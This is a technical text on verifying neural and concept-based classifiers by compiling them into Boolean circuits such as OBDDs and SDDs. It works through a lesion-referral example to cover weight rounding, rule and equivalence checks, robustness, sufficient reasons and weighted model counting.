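Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, give a rule for converting real weights to integers. They divide the weights and the bias (the negated threshold) by the largest absolute value among them, multiply by 10^p, where p is the number of digits of precision, and round down.

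For the lesion unit, one digit of precision gives 10A + 8B − 10C ≥ 5, which agrees with the original on all eight inputs. With p = 0, a coarser setting than any in their experiments, the unit becomes A − C ≥ 1. The border no longer affects the output, and the unit refers only asymmetric lesions of non-uniform colour. A check on this circuit would confirm the rule "never refer a lesion of uniform colour", although the original unit violates it when all three concepts are present. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) warn in *BDD4BNN* that, in general, a network with rounded weights need not keep the verified properties of the original.

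Rounding down every weight and the bias of a single unit with 0/1 inputs can only lower its score, so it may change an output from 1 to 0 but never from 0 to 1. If the rounded unit always refers a certain kind of lesion, so does the original, but a proof that the rounded unit never refers a certain kind may not hold for the original. Rounding up instead preserves "never" proofs but not necessarily "always" proofs. An engineer who wants to keep the original weights could therefore compile both versions and use the rounded-down one to check "always" rules and the rounded-up one to check "never" rules. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues try this. The method does not extend directly to several layers, where a hidden unit may count against the class.

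The rounding error is also bounded. Each of the n weights and the bias changes by less than one unit in the last digit kept. If α is the largest absolute value among them, rounding down can affect only inputs whose score exceeds the threshold by less than (n + 1)α/10^p. For the lesion unit at two digits, this bound is 0.046. The closest referral, a lesion with an irregular border and no other concept present, exceeds the threshold by 0.43, so rounding cannot change the function. With a hundred concepts, the closest case may be hard to find, so deploying the rounded unit is simpler.

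### Combining several layers

Connecting the circuits of several units usually breaks decomposability, because the units share inputs. Suppose a network has two hidden units and refers a lesion when both output 1. One unit is the lesion rule, and the other outputs 1 if A + C ≥ 1. The final AND gate then joins two circuits that both contain A and C.

Shi and colleagues restore tractability by compiling the combined circuit into a sentential decision diagram (SDD). An OBDD node distinguishes two cases, X = 0 and X = 1. An SDD node can distinguish any number of cases, each defined by a condition on a group of variables, as long as exactly one condition is true for every input. With A and B in one group and C in the other, the lesion rule is an SDD node with three cases:

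- if A and B are both 1, the output is 1;
- if exactly one of them is 1, the output is ¬C;
- if neither is 1, the output is 0.

The second hidden unit, A ∨ C, outputs 1 if A is 1 and C if A is 0.

The compiler combines two such nodes with AND by pairing every case of one with every case of the other. Of the six pairs here, it drops the two that are contradictory, such as "A and B are both 1" with "A is 0". For each of the other four, it combines the two outputs with AND. If A is 1 and B is 0, for example, the output is ¬C ∧ 1, which is ¬C. If A is 0 and B is 1, the output is ¬C ∧ C, which is 0. The other case where A is 0 also has output 0, so the compiler merges the two. The result again has three cases and is equivalent to A ∧ (B ∨ ¬C).

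OR works the same way. For negation, the compiler keeps the conditions and negates the outputs. With these three operations, it can process any circuit from the inputs upwards. It starts with an SDD for each variable, and at each gate applies the matching operation to the SDDs already built for the gate's inputs.

Combining SDDs of sizes s and t takes time proportional to s × t, and negation takes linear time. But the result of each step is the input of the next, so the sizes can multiply. The AND of 20 circuits with ten cases each could have up to 10^20 cases. Contradictions and merging usually keep the number far lower, but this isn't guaranteed. Intermediate circuits can also be much larger than the final one, so a compiler may run out of memory even if the final circuit is small.

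This problem affects even a single linear layer when there are many classes. Predicting one bird species requires 199 comparisons, and the AND of them all may have a large OBDD even if each comparison has a small one. Some rules can be verified with only one comparison. For example, if a single rival species always outscores species y when concept c is present, the model never predicts y when c is present.

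Darwiche also describes top-down compilers, which record the steps of an exhaustive search for satisfying assignments and turn the record into a circuit. They tend to need less memory than bottom-up compilers but normally accept only formulas written as an AND of ORs. For bottom-up compilation, there are free libraries for OBDDs (CUDD) and SDDs (the SDD library and its Python wrapper, PySDD), and Shi and colleagues have published the compiler from their experiments as nnf2sdd.

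### Variable orders and vtrees

The order in which an OBDD tests its variables can greatly change its size. For example, a rule might refer a patient with ten lesions if any lesion i has both an asymmetric shape (Aᵢ) and an irregular border (Bᵢ). In the order A₁, B₁, A₂, B₂ and so on, the diagram has 20 decision nodes, because after each pair either the answer is 1 or the earlier lesions no longer matter. If the diagram tests all ten asymmetry concepts before the first border concept, it needs 2,046 nodes, because the borders that matter depend on exactly which lesions were asymmetric.

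The lesion rule's diagram has four nodes in any variable order, because A, B and ¬C play the same role in a majority vote. For a general function, finding the best order is NP-hard, so engineers rely on heuristics or trial and error. For example, when Tang and colleagues reproduced the exact method of Shi and colleagues, they tried 100 random orders and kept the smallest diagram.

An SDD follows a variable tree (vtree) instead of a variable order. A vtree is a binary tree with one variable at each leaf. At each branching point, the variables on the left define the cases, and the output in each case depends on the variables on the right. The SDD for the lesion rule used a vtree with A and B on the left and C on the right. If every left branch is a single variable, the only cases are X = 1 and X = 0, and the SDD is an OBDD. For some functions, a well-chosen vtree gives an SDD that is exponentially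 smaller than any OBDD. But there are many more vtrees than orders, and a poor vtree can be just as harmful as a poor order.

### Circuit sizes in experiments

Shi and colleagues trained their digit networks with smooth activations, then replaced these with step activations. The network that separated 0 from 1 became an SDD with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. The two networks that separated 1 from 2 had the same design but became SDDs with 1,298 and 203 nodes. A network's design is therefore a poor guide to the size of its circuit, which depends on what the network has learned.

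In these networks, each first-layer unit takes a patch of nine pixels as input, each second-layer unit takes four first-layer outputs, and the final unit takes a 3 × 3 grid. The exact method needs little computation for units this small, but it would be impractical for a single unit that took all 256 of the network's inputs.

To test the whole-number method, Shi and colleagues trained a single unit on all 256 pixels to separate 0 from 1. Average accuracy over ten training runs was 98.6% at two digits of precision and about 97.8% at one. The OBDD grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten runs ran out of memory. The nW bound explains this growth, because W grows tenfold with each digit. With 256 weights and a threshold, each at most 100 in absolute value, nW is about 6.6 million at two digits. At five digits it is about 6.6 billion.

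Zhang and colleagues avoid large weights by studying binarised networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1. A hidden unit then outputs 1 when at least k of its n inputs have the right value. The unit's diagram only has to count how many inputs so far have the right value, which takes k(n − k + 1) nodes. The whole-number lesion rule requires at least two of A, B and ¬C, so its diagram has 2 × 2 = 4 nodes, like the one built by hand. For 112 concepts, the largest possible diagram has 56 × 57 = 3,192 nodes.

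The tool BDD4BNN handles networks with up to 784 inputs and 200 hidden units. An earlier method, which learned the diagram from queries, reached about 64 inputs and five hidden units. BDD4BNN compiles a network together with a chosen region of inputs, so its diagrams describe the network's behavior in that region. Restricting the inputs could also help with concepts. If a rule only concerns birds with black wings, an engineer can fix that concept first and compile what is left.

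Tang and colleagues build diagrams for single units with boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one. The algorithm starts with all 2^n inputs and their correct outputs at one node. In each round it picks the variable that best separates the 1s from the 0s, splits every unfinished node on that variable, and merges nodes with a similar share of 1s. It stops when every node contains only 1s or only 0s.

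The algorithm does not need a variable order, and the size of the diagram is at most on the order of (n²/ρ⁴) ln(1/ρ), where n is the number of inputs and ρ is the unit's margin. With inputs written as −1 and 1, the margin is the smallest distance between the score and the threshold, as a share of the total weight, for the weights that make this share largest. For a majority vote among three inputs, it is 1/3, because the closest vote is two to one. The algorithm goes through all 2^n input combinations, so it suits units that read nine pixels but not a linear layer over a hundred concepts.

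On ten digit networks similar to those of Shi and colleagues, the boosting method produced circuits with 1,595 to 4,963 gates, compared with 3,994 to 6,049 for the exact method. The boosting circuit was smaller for every network, with about 37% fewer gates on average. The whole-number method at two digits needed 37,474 to 51,952 gates, but this probably exaggerates the difference because its diagrams don't seem to have been reduced to their smallest form. At four digits, seven of the ten circuits had exactly 57,511 gates, which would be unlikely after full reduction, since the smallest form depends on what each network learned.

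These gate counts are for the connected circuits before compilation into an SDD. Tang and colleagues expect smaller circuits to lead to smaller SDDs. But for a given vtree, each function has only one fully merged SDD, so a smaller starting circuit can reduce the time and memory needed for compilation without changing the final size. In their experiment, replacing one trained network's smooth activations with step activations lowered its test accuracy from 99.73% to 99.22%, before any rounding of weights.

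*Tensor Decomposition Meets Knowledge Compilation* (Onaka, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) studies another representation, tensor trains, which store one matrix for each value of each variable and evaluate a function by multiplying the matrices that match the input. Onaka and colleagues prove that tensor trains are more compact than OBDDs and support the same operations in polynomial time. Their result is theoretical and concerns Boolean functions in general, and they do not offer a compiler for neural networks.

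*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) gives an idea of current limits. According to its survey of related work, no SDD compiler can handle the rules of 6 × 6 Sudoku. A compiler for a less restrictive type of circuit can, but 9 × 9 Sudoku defeats it too, and its circuits work only with probabilities that treat the variables as independent. With one variable for each digit in each cell, 6 × 6 Sudoku has 216 variables, fewer than the pixels in the digit images that Shi and colleagues compiled in 2020. The number of variables is clearly not what decides whether compilation succeeds. (The same survey mentions approximate compilers, which produce one circuit that gives a lower bound and another that gives an upper bound.)

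### Tens of concepts and hundreds of pixels

Compilation always succeeds when there are few enough concepts. An OBDD has at most 2^i nodes for the (i + 1)th variable in its order, and the limit is lower near the bottom, where few distinct functions remain. Summing these limits gives at most 765 decision nodes for any Boolean function of 12 concepts, and at most 131,069 for 20. The limits hold whether the function comes from a tree, a linear layer or a deep network with ordinary activations. A program can evaluate the network on all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 hard concepts and build the diagram from the results, so the network does not have to be compiled unit by unit. A multilayer predictor for MNIST addition, which has 20 concepts, could be compiled exactly in this way, without step activations or rounded weights.

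With so few concepts, however, compilation saves little work, because a program can check most rules by going through the same combinations. The circuit becomes valuable above about 30 concepts, where there are more than a billion combinations. With many more concepts, the engineer has to rely on the predictor's structure to compile it.

A classifier that takes pixels as input is harder to compile than one that takes concepts, because an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels and a network needs many layers to extract anything useful from single pixels. In a concept bottleneck model, the encoder extracts the concepts outside the circuit, so the task predictor to be compiled can be a single layer or a tree.

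Concepts have one disadvantage, which is that each unit of a typical task predictor reads all of them, whereas convolutional networks, like those in the digit experiments, have units that read only small patches. A network with 50 hidden units over 112 concepts may therefore be harder to compile than a digit network with 256 pixels. The easiest predictors to compile are decision trees, rule memories like that of Debot and colleagues, and single linear layers with small whole-number weights. The experiments above give little reason to expect that a wide multilayer predictor over a hundred concepts can be compiled.

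### Functions without a small circuit

Compilation sometimes fails because no small circuit exists. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) determines which common types of constraint compile into small circuits. The paper studies background knowledge about which labels can occur together, but its results apply to any Boolean function, including a task predictor.

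A requirement that exactly, at least or at most k of n variables be true, such as "the first image shows exactly one digit", compiles easily because the circuit only has to count. Hierarchies also compile easily if they form a tree, as when "sparrow" implies "bird" and "bird" implies "animal". But Ledaguenel and colleagues note that several counting requirements joined by AND can be impossible to compile compactly, even though each is easy alone. The hidden units of a binarised network are counting requirements, so small diagrams for the units do not guarantee a small circuit for the network.

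Their main negative result concerns matching constraints. A matching is a set of edges in a graph, no two of which share an endpoint. Suppose a model has a concept for every pair of neighbouring people in a photograph, and the concept is 1 if the two are shaking hands. Each person can shake only one hand at a time, which is easy to write as a rule: for any two pairs that share a person, at least one of the two concepts must be 0.

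Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that these constraints have no compact DNNF, using a k × k grid graph in which each point has at most four neighbours. Their proof uses treewidth, which measures how far the links between variables are from forming a tree. A formula written as an AND of ORs with m variables and treewidth τ has an SDD of size at most on the order of m × 2^τ, so low treewidth makes compilation easy. When the clauses are short and each variable appears in only a few of them, as in the handshake rule, every equivalent DNNF has a size that grows exponentially with the treewidth. On the grid, the treewidth grows in proportion to k, so the smallest DNNF grows exponentially with k, while the number of variables grows only with k².

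OBDDs, SDDs and d-DNNFs are all types of DNNF, so for large grids no variable order, vtree or better compiler can help. A question about matchings can still be easy to answer when compilation fails. If each pair has its own independent probability, a standard graph algorithm finds the most probable valid set of handshakes in polynomial time, without a circuit.

The bird and lesion predictors contain no such constraints, but a predictor over relations between objects in a scene might. If its circuit grows too large, an engineer can use fewer concepts or smaller weights and measure the accuracy again, or compile only the cases that appear in a rule. The engineer can also give each question to a SAT solver, as Kresse and colleagues do for logic gate networks. Ledaguenel and colleagues point out that a solver can be faster than a compiled circuit on a particular question, because it can adapt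 its search to that question, while a circuit repeats the same computation every time.

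## Checking consistency, equivalence and robustness

Once f is a circuit, an engineer can write each check as a formula and run it with a few passes from the inputs to the output. The type of circuit determines which checks are fast.

In the table, s is the size of the circuit for f, n is the number of concepts, and t is a fixed set of concept values, such as A = 0 and C = 1. The function f[X=1] is f with X set to 1, and f ⊕ g is true where f and g differ. The circuit columns give the order of the running time, and "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The last column covers giving the predictor to a SAT solver as a formula, without compiling it.

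| Check | Formula | OBDD | SDD | d-DNNF | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict the class given t | f ∧ t has no solution | s | s | s | 1 call |
| Always predict the class given t | ¬f ∧ t has no solution | s | s | s, by counting | 1 call |
| General rule ρ, compiled to size r | f ∧ ¬ρ has no solution | s × r, same variable order | s × r, same vtree | hard | 1 call |
| Equivalence with g, of size r | f ⊕ g has no solution | s + r, same order | polynomial, same vtree | randomised test only | 1 call |
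| Concept X never counts against the class | f[X=0] ∧ ¬f[X=1] has no solution | s² | s² | hard | 1 call |
| Number of violations | count of f ∧ t | s | s | s, if smooth | no direct method |
| Distance from one case to a changed decision | fewest flips that change f | s | s | s × n² | about log n calls |
| Average distance | mean over all 2^n rows | can be exponential | can be exponential | no general method | no direct method |
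| One minimal sufficient reason | fewest values kept, by dropping one at a time | s × n | s × n | s × n | n calls |

Most of the complexity bounds for the circuit operations come from Chan and Darwiche, from Darwiche and Marquis, and from Shih's thesis *Explaining Classifiers* (2019), or follow directly from the operations they describe. A single solver call can take exponential time, although many finish quickly in practice.

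### Rules and counterexamples

The rule "never refer a lesion that is symmetric and uniform in colour" means that f ∧ C ∧ ¬A has no solution. In the lesion rule's OBDD, setting A to 0 leads to node B₁. From there, B = 0 gives 0, and B = 1 leads to C₀, which also gives 0 because C is 1. No path to 1 remains, so the rule holds.

Checking an "always refer" rule requires ¬f in place of f. An OBDD can be negated by swapping its two answers. Darwiche and Marquis know of no comparably fast way to negate a d-DNNF circuit, but the rule can be checked by counting instead. If t leaves m concepts free, the rule holds exactly when all 2^m matching rows are referrals. For the rule "always refer an asymmetric lesion with an irregular border", only C is free and both matching rows are referrals, so the rule holds. Counting requires determinism, so a circuit that is only decomposable supports "never" checks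 in polynomial time but not "always" checks, unless P = NP.

When a check fails, any remaining path to the answer 1 is a counterexample. For "never refer a lesion of uniform colour", the path A = 1, B = 1 with C = 1 shows the problem. Counting then measures how widespread it is. As Darwiche explains, the engineer puts a 0 on ¬C instead of a 1 and repeats the usual count on the smooth circuit. The result is 1, so the model refers one of the four possible lesions of uniform colour. (With probabilities in place of the 1s, the same pass gives the chance of a violation.)

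Some requirements contain alternatives. For example, a clinic may want every referred lesion to be asymmetric or to have both an irregular border and non-uniform colour. This requirement is A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C), which is equivalent to (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ ¬C), so the engineer can check the two parts separately. The first forbids referrals with A = 0 and B = 0, the second forbids those with A = 0 and C = 1, and f satisfies both. This method works on any of the circuits, but some requirements split into exponentially many parts. With an OBDD, the engineer can instead compile the whole requirement in the same variable order and combine it with f in one step. If the two diagrams use different orders, no polynomial-time method exists for this check unless P = NP.

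### Comparing two predictors

For a given variable order, each function has exactly one reduced OBDD. The real-valued lesion rule and its whole-number version have the same four-node diagram, which proves they are equivalent. In general, software can compare two diagrams node by node. The check is even faster if the software stores each function only once, because equivalent predictors then share the same root node.

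With the threshold raised to 1.0, the diagram has three nodes and represents g = A ∧ (B ∨ ¬C). The engineer can combine the diagrams for f and g to find out how much changed. The formula f ∧ ¬g has one solution, A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0, while g ∧ ¬f has none, so the change removes one referral and adds none.

Chan and Darwiche suggest equivalence tests for finding out whether rounding a model's parameters, adding training data or switching to another learning algorithm changes any decision. Their compiler also reports how far the threshold can move safely. For each node, it records the range of remaining thresholds that lead to the same function. With the original real-valued weights, these ranges are:

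| Node | Function | Remaining threshold |
|---|---|---|
| C₀ | ¬C | above −1.05, up to 0 |
| B₀ | B ∨ ¬C | above −1.05, up to −0.10 |
| B₁ | B ∧ ¬C | above 0, up to 0.95 |
| A₁ | the lesion rule | above 0.10, up to 0.95 |

The range for A₁ follows from the two nodes below it. If A is 0, the threshold passes unchanged to B₁, so it must lie between 0 and 0.95. If A is 1, the threshold drops by 1.15 before it reaches B₀, so it must start between 0.10 and 1.05. Both conditions hold between 0.10 and 0.95, which includes 0.52 but not 1.0. By the same reasoning, if the threshold stays at 0.52, the weight for asymmetry can be at least 0.62 and less than 1.57 without changing a decision.

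Chan and Darwiche give the example of a classifier that infers pregnancy from three tests, with a prior probability of 0.87. Its decisions stay the same for any prior of at least 0.684 and below 0.970. If a parameter changes within such a range, an engineer does not need to repeat any proofs.

For d-DNNF circuits, which have no unique form, Darwiche and Marquis mention a randomised equivalence test. The test assigns each concept a random number p and its negation 1 − p, then multiplies at AND gates and adds at OR gates. Equivalent circuits always produce the same result, while non-equivalent ones almost never do. With 0.3 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C, the original rule gives 0.612 and the version with the raised threshold gives 0.276. One mismatch proves that two functions differ, but agreement is only strong evidence that they are the same. A safety case that requires proof should therefore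 use OBDDs or SDDs.

### The direction of each concept's effect

Clinicians would expect that adding a warning sign never cancels a referral. For a linear layer, checking the signs of the weights is enough to verify this, but in a tree or a multilayer network, the same concept can count in favour of referral in one context and against it in another.

Shih checks such expectations by comparing f[X=0] with f[X=1]. For asymmetry, f[A=0] is B ∧ ¬C and f[A=1] is B ∨ ¬C. The first implies the second, so changing A from 0 to 1 can add a referral but never remove one. The same is true of B, while changing C (uniform colour) from 0 to 1 can remove a referral but never add one. A function is monotone if every input works in the positive direction, and unate if each input works in a single direction, positive or negative. The lesion rule is therefore unate but not monotone.

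One of Shih's case studies is a classifier that uses 24 yes-or-no features to judge whether a student has learned kinematics. The compiled diagram shows that the classifier is monotone, so getting more answers right cannot change a student's result from pass to fail. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) also reports similar case studies from educational assessment and medical diagnosis.

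Checking monotonicity in X is hard for d-DNNF circuits. For any two d-DNNFs p and q that do not contain X, the circuit (¬X ∧ p) ∨ (X ∧ q) is also a d-DNNF. Changing X from false to true never changes this circuit's output from true to false exactly when p implies q. A polynomial-time monotonicity test could therefore also test implication between d-DNNFs in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

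A concept that has no effect on the output also does not appear in a reduced OBDD. In their network for distinguishing the digits 0 and 1, Shi and colleagues found a block of unused pixels near the middle of the image. These pixels fed a single second-layer filter whose output never affected the answer. In a concept bottleneck model, the same test could show that a concept clinicians consider important has no influence on the class.

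### Impossible combinations

Some rows of the truth table describe cases that cannot occur. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) gives the examples of a patient recorded as pregnant but not as a woman, and a date with two months. A counterexample of this kind is not a real failure, so the engineer can exclude such cases with a domain constraint κ, a formula that is true only for possible rows.

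Suppose, again for illustration, that a clinic believes no lesion with an irregular border is uniform in colour. The constraint κ is then ¬(B ∧ C). Without κ, the rule "never refer a lesion of uniform colour" fails at A = B = C = 1. To repeat the check with κ, the engineer compiles it in the same variable order and combines it with f using AND. The result is (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C, which is 0 whenever C is 1, so the rule now holds.

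The formula for checking an "always" rule is ¬f ∧ κ ∧ t, which is true when the model fails to refer a possible case covered by the rule. An engineer who replaces f with f ∧ κ and then negates the result will count every impossible row as a failure. The rule "always refer an asymmetric lesion with an irregular border" would then fail at A = B = C = 1, although the model refers that lesion and κ excludes it.

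Constraints also affect equivalence. The simpler predictor ¬C ∧ (A ∨ B) differs from f only at A = B = C = 1, which κ rules out, so the two are interchangeable under κ. Their OBDDs still differ, so the engineer has to combine each with κ before comparing them.

A wrong constraint hides real failures. If even a few lesions have an irregular border and uniform colour, some of them may also be asymmetric, and the model will refer these even though the check passed. In this example, the check passes only because κ excludes the one row that is a counterexample. An engineer should therefore report the result both with and without the constraint, and look for labelled examples that violate it. One correctly labelled violation disproves κ, but finding none is only weak evidence for it.

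A constraint can also be so strict that it leaves nothing to check. If κ excluded every lesion of uniform colour, any rule about such lesions would pass. Counting the solutions of κ ∧ C avoids this mistake. Here there are two solutions, both without an irregular border.

The encoder's output may violate a constraint κ even if κ is true of all lesions, just as an encoder could label a face both bald and blond. The proof then applies to the deployed model only if the rounding step enforces κ.

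### Distance to a changed decision

A referral is fragile if one misread concept would reverse it. Shi and colleagues define the robustness of a decision as the smallest number of inputs that must flip to change it. A lesion with all three warning signs has a robustness of 2, because it is still referred after losing any one of them.

Shih gives a short procedure for computing this number on an OBDD. For a referred lesion, each node gets the minimum number of flips needed to reach the answer 0 from there. The answer 0 gets zero, and the answer 1 gets infinity because 0 can't be reached from it. Every other node gets the smaller of two numbers: the number for the branch that matches the lesion's actual value, or one more than the number for the other branch.

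For the lesion A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the calculation runs from the bottom up:

- C₀ needs 1 flip, because the actual value leads to the answer 1 and the other value leads to 0.
- B₁ needs 1, either by flipping B or by keeping it and flipping C.
- B₀ needs 2, because B must flip first and then C.
- A₁ needs 2, either by keeping A and continuing from B₀ or by flipping A and continuing from B₁.

The procedure visits each node once. For a lesion that is not referred, the two answers swap roles.

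A d-DNNF needs a different method, because the nearest non-referral is a solution of ¬f. One option is to count the referrals at each distance from the lesion. A single pass can do this if it stores a separate count at every gate for each number of flips. The robustness is the smallest distance at which some lesion is not a referral. Here, all three lesions one flip away are referrals but none of the three lesions two flips away are, so the robustness is again 2.

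The robustness of the whole predictor is the average over all rows. In the lesion rule, the row with all three warning signs and the row with none need two flips each, and the other six need one each, so the average is (2 × 2 + 6 × 1) / 8 = 1.25 flips.

With hundreds of inputs, nobody can go through the rows individually, so Shi and colleagues compute the average from a sequence of circuits. The first, h₁, is f itself. The next, h₂, contains the referrals that survive any single flip, which is the AND of f[X=0] and f[X=1] over all concepts X. For the lesion rule, this gives

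(B ∧ ¬C) ∧ (A ∧ ¬C) ∧ (A ∧ B) = A ∧ B ∧ ¬C.

Repeating the step on h₂ gives h₃ = 0, so no referral remains a referral under every pair of flips. Of the four referrals, three are in h₁ but not h₂ and have robustness 1, and the fourth is in h₂ and has robustness 2. Their total robustness is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Running the algorithm on ¬f gives another 5 for the non-referrals, so the average robustness is again 10/8 = 1.25. Each round combines many circuits with AND, so the intermediate circuits can grow exponentially even if f is small.

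Average robustness is also harder to compute in theory than the robustness of a single decision. Deciding whether a single decision has a robustness of at least k is coNP-complete. A "no" answer to a problem in coNP has a short proof, which here is a nearby row with the opposite decision. Shi and colleagues prove that deciding whether the positive rows contribute at least a given amount to the average is PP-hard, where PP is the class of problems that ask whether most assignments satisfy a formula. Their proof adds a new variable Z to a formula p. In p ∧ Z, flipping Z changes every positive decision, so each positive row has a robustness of exactly 1. Adding up these values counts the solutions of p, so a fast way to compute average robustness would also be a fast way to count solutions.

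### Why uniform averages can mislead

Shi and colleagues used this algorithm to compare their two networks for telling a handwritten 1 from a 2. The most robust image needed 27 flips in the first network and 13 in the second. These results are exact, while an earlier method based on approximate counting had scaled only to 10 × 10 images.

The first network's average robustness was 3.3 times the second's over all possible images, but only 1.7 times on test images. Neither average shows much about the worst cases. For some test images, a single flip changed the second network's answer.

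The problem can be even worse with concepts. In MNIST addition, only 100 of the 1,048,576 rows have exactly one digit per image, so more than 99.99% of the rows in a uniform average would be impossible. Distances would also be misleading, because changing a digit from 3 to 4 takes two flips, one to remove the 3 and one to add the 4, and any single flip from a possible row leads to an impossible one. A predictor could seem fragile only because of how it behaves on rows it should never receive.

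A domain constraint solves both problems. For the positive rows, the engineer starts the algorithm from κ → f, which is 0 only for possible rows with a negative decision, and includes κ in every count. For the negative rows, the engineer does the same with ¬f in place of f. With the clinic's constraint, the lesion rule has six possible rows and an average robustness of 8/6, or about 1.33. This average still gives every possible row the same weight, however common it is. The average over real examples is more informative about how a model behaves in use, and it takes only one linear pass per example.

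### Sufficient reasons

A clinician may want to know which concepts were enough to cause a referral. A sufficient reason, or prime-implicant explanation, is a set of the lesion's concept values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are. Removing any value from the set would break the guarantee. Each such set is also a verified "always" rule.

An engineer can find a reason by dropping values one at a time and checking whether the rest still guarantee the decision. For the lesion with all three warning signs, the engineer can drop asymmetry (A) because the irregular border (B) and non-uniform colour (¬C) still guarantee referral. Neither of those guarantees referral alone, so the reason is B ∧ ¬C. Dropping values in a different order can give A ∧ B or A ∧ ¬C instead. If the lesion had uniform colour, A ∧ B would be the only reason.

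This method finds a reason that cannot be shortened, but there may be another with fewer values. Shih gives an algorithm that finds all such irreducible reasons on an OBDD. For each concept X, it first finds the reasons that do not mention X, which are the reasons for f[X=0] ∧ f[X=1], and then those that need X's actual value. A decision can have very many reasons, and the repeated AND operations can produce large diagrams.

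Shih applied this to a classifier that diagnoses printer faults from 16 features. In one case, the shortest reason for concluding that the printer was offline was that the printer icon was greyed out, the problem was repeatable, and the graphics were not distorted. A technician can judge whether that makes sense. In Shi and colleagues' digit network, the three white pixels that were sufficient for a 0 are just as rigorous a reason, but they are useful mainly for showing how easily the network can be fooled. Reasons are easier to judge when they are expressed in concepts, provided the concepts match their names.

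*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) distinguishes reasons that guarantee a decision from minimal changes that would reverse it. A lesion that is asymmetric, with a regular border and non-uniform colour, has only one sufficient reason for referral, its asymmetry together with its non-uniform colour (A ∧ ¬C). Making the lesion symmetric would reverse the decision, and so would making its colour uniform. The sufficient reason explains the referral, and the minimal changes show which misreadings could have caused it.

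Sufficient reasons can also expose bias. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls a classifier biased if it can make decisions based on protected features, and notes that the reasons behind an unbiased decision sometimes prove that the classifier is biased. Suppose C stood for a patient's sex instead of colour. The decision for A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 would not depend on sex, because A ∧ B is sufficient. But A ∧ ¬C is also a sufficient reason, and A alone is not enough, so referral must depend on C for some patient with A = 1, in this case the one with B = 0.

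Domain constraints can shorten reasons. Gorji and Rubin prove that the right function to explain is κ → f, which treats impossible rows as if they had the same decision as the case being explained. Under the clinic's constraint, the reason for the decision on a symmetric lesion with an irregular border and non-uniform colour is B alone instead of B ∧ ¬C, because an irregular border rules out uniform colour. The more obvious choice, κ ∧ f, would make reasons longer, because they would have to rule out every impossible row.

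They tested this on a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injury, trained on data from a clinical trial. For one patient, the path through the tree contained five conditions. The sufficient reason had four conditions when the constraints were ignored, and the shortest had three when they were taken into account. A second experiment used finished games of noughts and crosses, with the constraint that players take turns. One resulting reason was that X must have won if three particular squares are empty and O occupies a certain corner. This is correct, but the argument rests almost entirely on the constraint, so if the constraint were wrong, the explanation would be wrong too, however convincing it looked.

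### Circuits or a SAT solver

For a single yes-or-no question, a SAT solver can usually handle larger predictors than a compiler can. The solver only has to find one counterexample or prove that none exists, while a compiler has to represent the predictor's output for every row. Shi and colleagues describe solver-based methods as inherently more scalable for this reason. A solver can also find how many concepts must flip to change a decision. The engineer checks whether any row within k flips has the opposite decision and uses binary search to find the smallest such k, which takes about seven solver calls for 112 concepts.

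Solvers are much less suitable for counting violations. An ordinary solver would have to find one, exclude it and search again, which is impractical if there are billions. Approximate counting programs return only estimates, but they can handle some predictors that are too large to compile.

Circuits can also be used for questions that combine search and counting, such as whether there is a value of A for which most combinations of B and C lead to referral. A = 1 is such a value, because three of the four combinations lead to referral. With an OBDD that tests A first, this can be checked in one pass by counting the combinations that lead to referral under each value of A and taking the larger count. Darwiche (2022) describes the corresponding conditions for other circuits, including a type of SDD that handles two nested layers of counting.

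Whether compilation is worthwhile also depends on how long it takes. One of Chan and Darwiche's naive Bayes classifiers, for mushrooms, had about 10^14 possible inputs but needed only 43,638 nodes, and diagrams of about 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds to build. Shih's classifiers were general Bayesian networks, which are harder to compile. The kinematics classifier took more than three hours, although its diagram had only 47 nodes. If a solver needed ten seconds per question, compiling that classifier would save time only after about 1,200 questions.

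Some checks quickly reach that many solver calls. Finding the distance to a changed decision for each of 5,000 test images would take about 35,000 calls, at seven per image. Checking one safety rule before a release takes a single call, so an engineer who needs only that check has little reason to compile.

An error in the compiler affects every later answer, so the risk grows as the compiled diagram is reused. Where the input space was small enough, Shih checked some of the diagrams by comparing them with the original network on every input. For larger predictors, an engineer can compare the two on many sampled inputs and use a SAT solver to confirm any important finding that no counterexample exists.

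## Answering conditional questions with probabilistic circuits

Most of the checks so far determine whether something can happen. An engineer may also want to know how often it happens, for example what share of lesions the model refers or how likely a referred lesion is to be uniform in colour. We can compute these from the compiled circuit too, once we assign probabilities to its inputs.

### From gates to arithmetic

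To count a circuit's solutions, we set every input to 1, multiply at AND gates and add at OR gates. In an arithmetic circuit, the inputs carry weights. For example, if 30% of lesions are asymmetric, A gets 0.3 and ¬A gets 0.7. The same pass then computes the weighted model count (WMC). *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits* (Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen, 2025) defines the WMC as the sum, over all satisfying assignments, of the product of each assignment's weights. If the weights are the probabilities of independent concepts, the WMC is the probability that the formula is true.

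Suppose that 30% of lesions are asymmetric, 40% have an irregular border and 60% are uniform in colour, all independently. The smooth circuit for the lesion rule is

(¬C ∧ {[A ∧ (B ∨ ¬B)] ∨ [¬A ∧ B]}) ∨ (C ∧ A ∧ B),

and its arithmetic version gives

0.4 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4) + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.232 + 0.072 = 0.304.

The model therefore refers 30.4% of lesions. As with counting, this calculation works only because the circuit is decomposable and deterministic. With the non-deterministic A ∨ B in the inner bracket, the circuit would add 0.3 and 0.4 to get 0.7 instead of 0.58, and the final answer would be 0.352. With larger input probabilities, the result could exceed 1.

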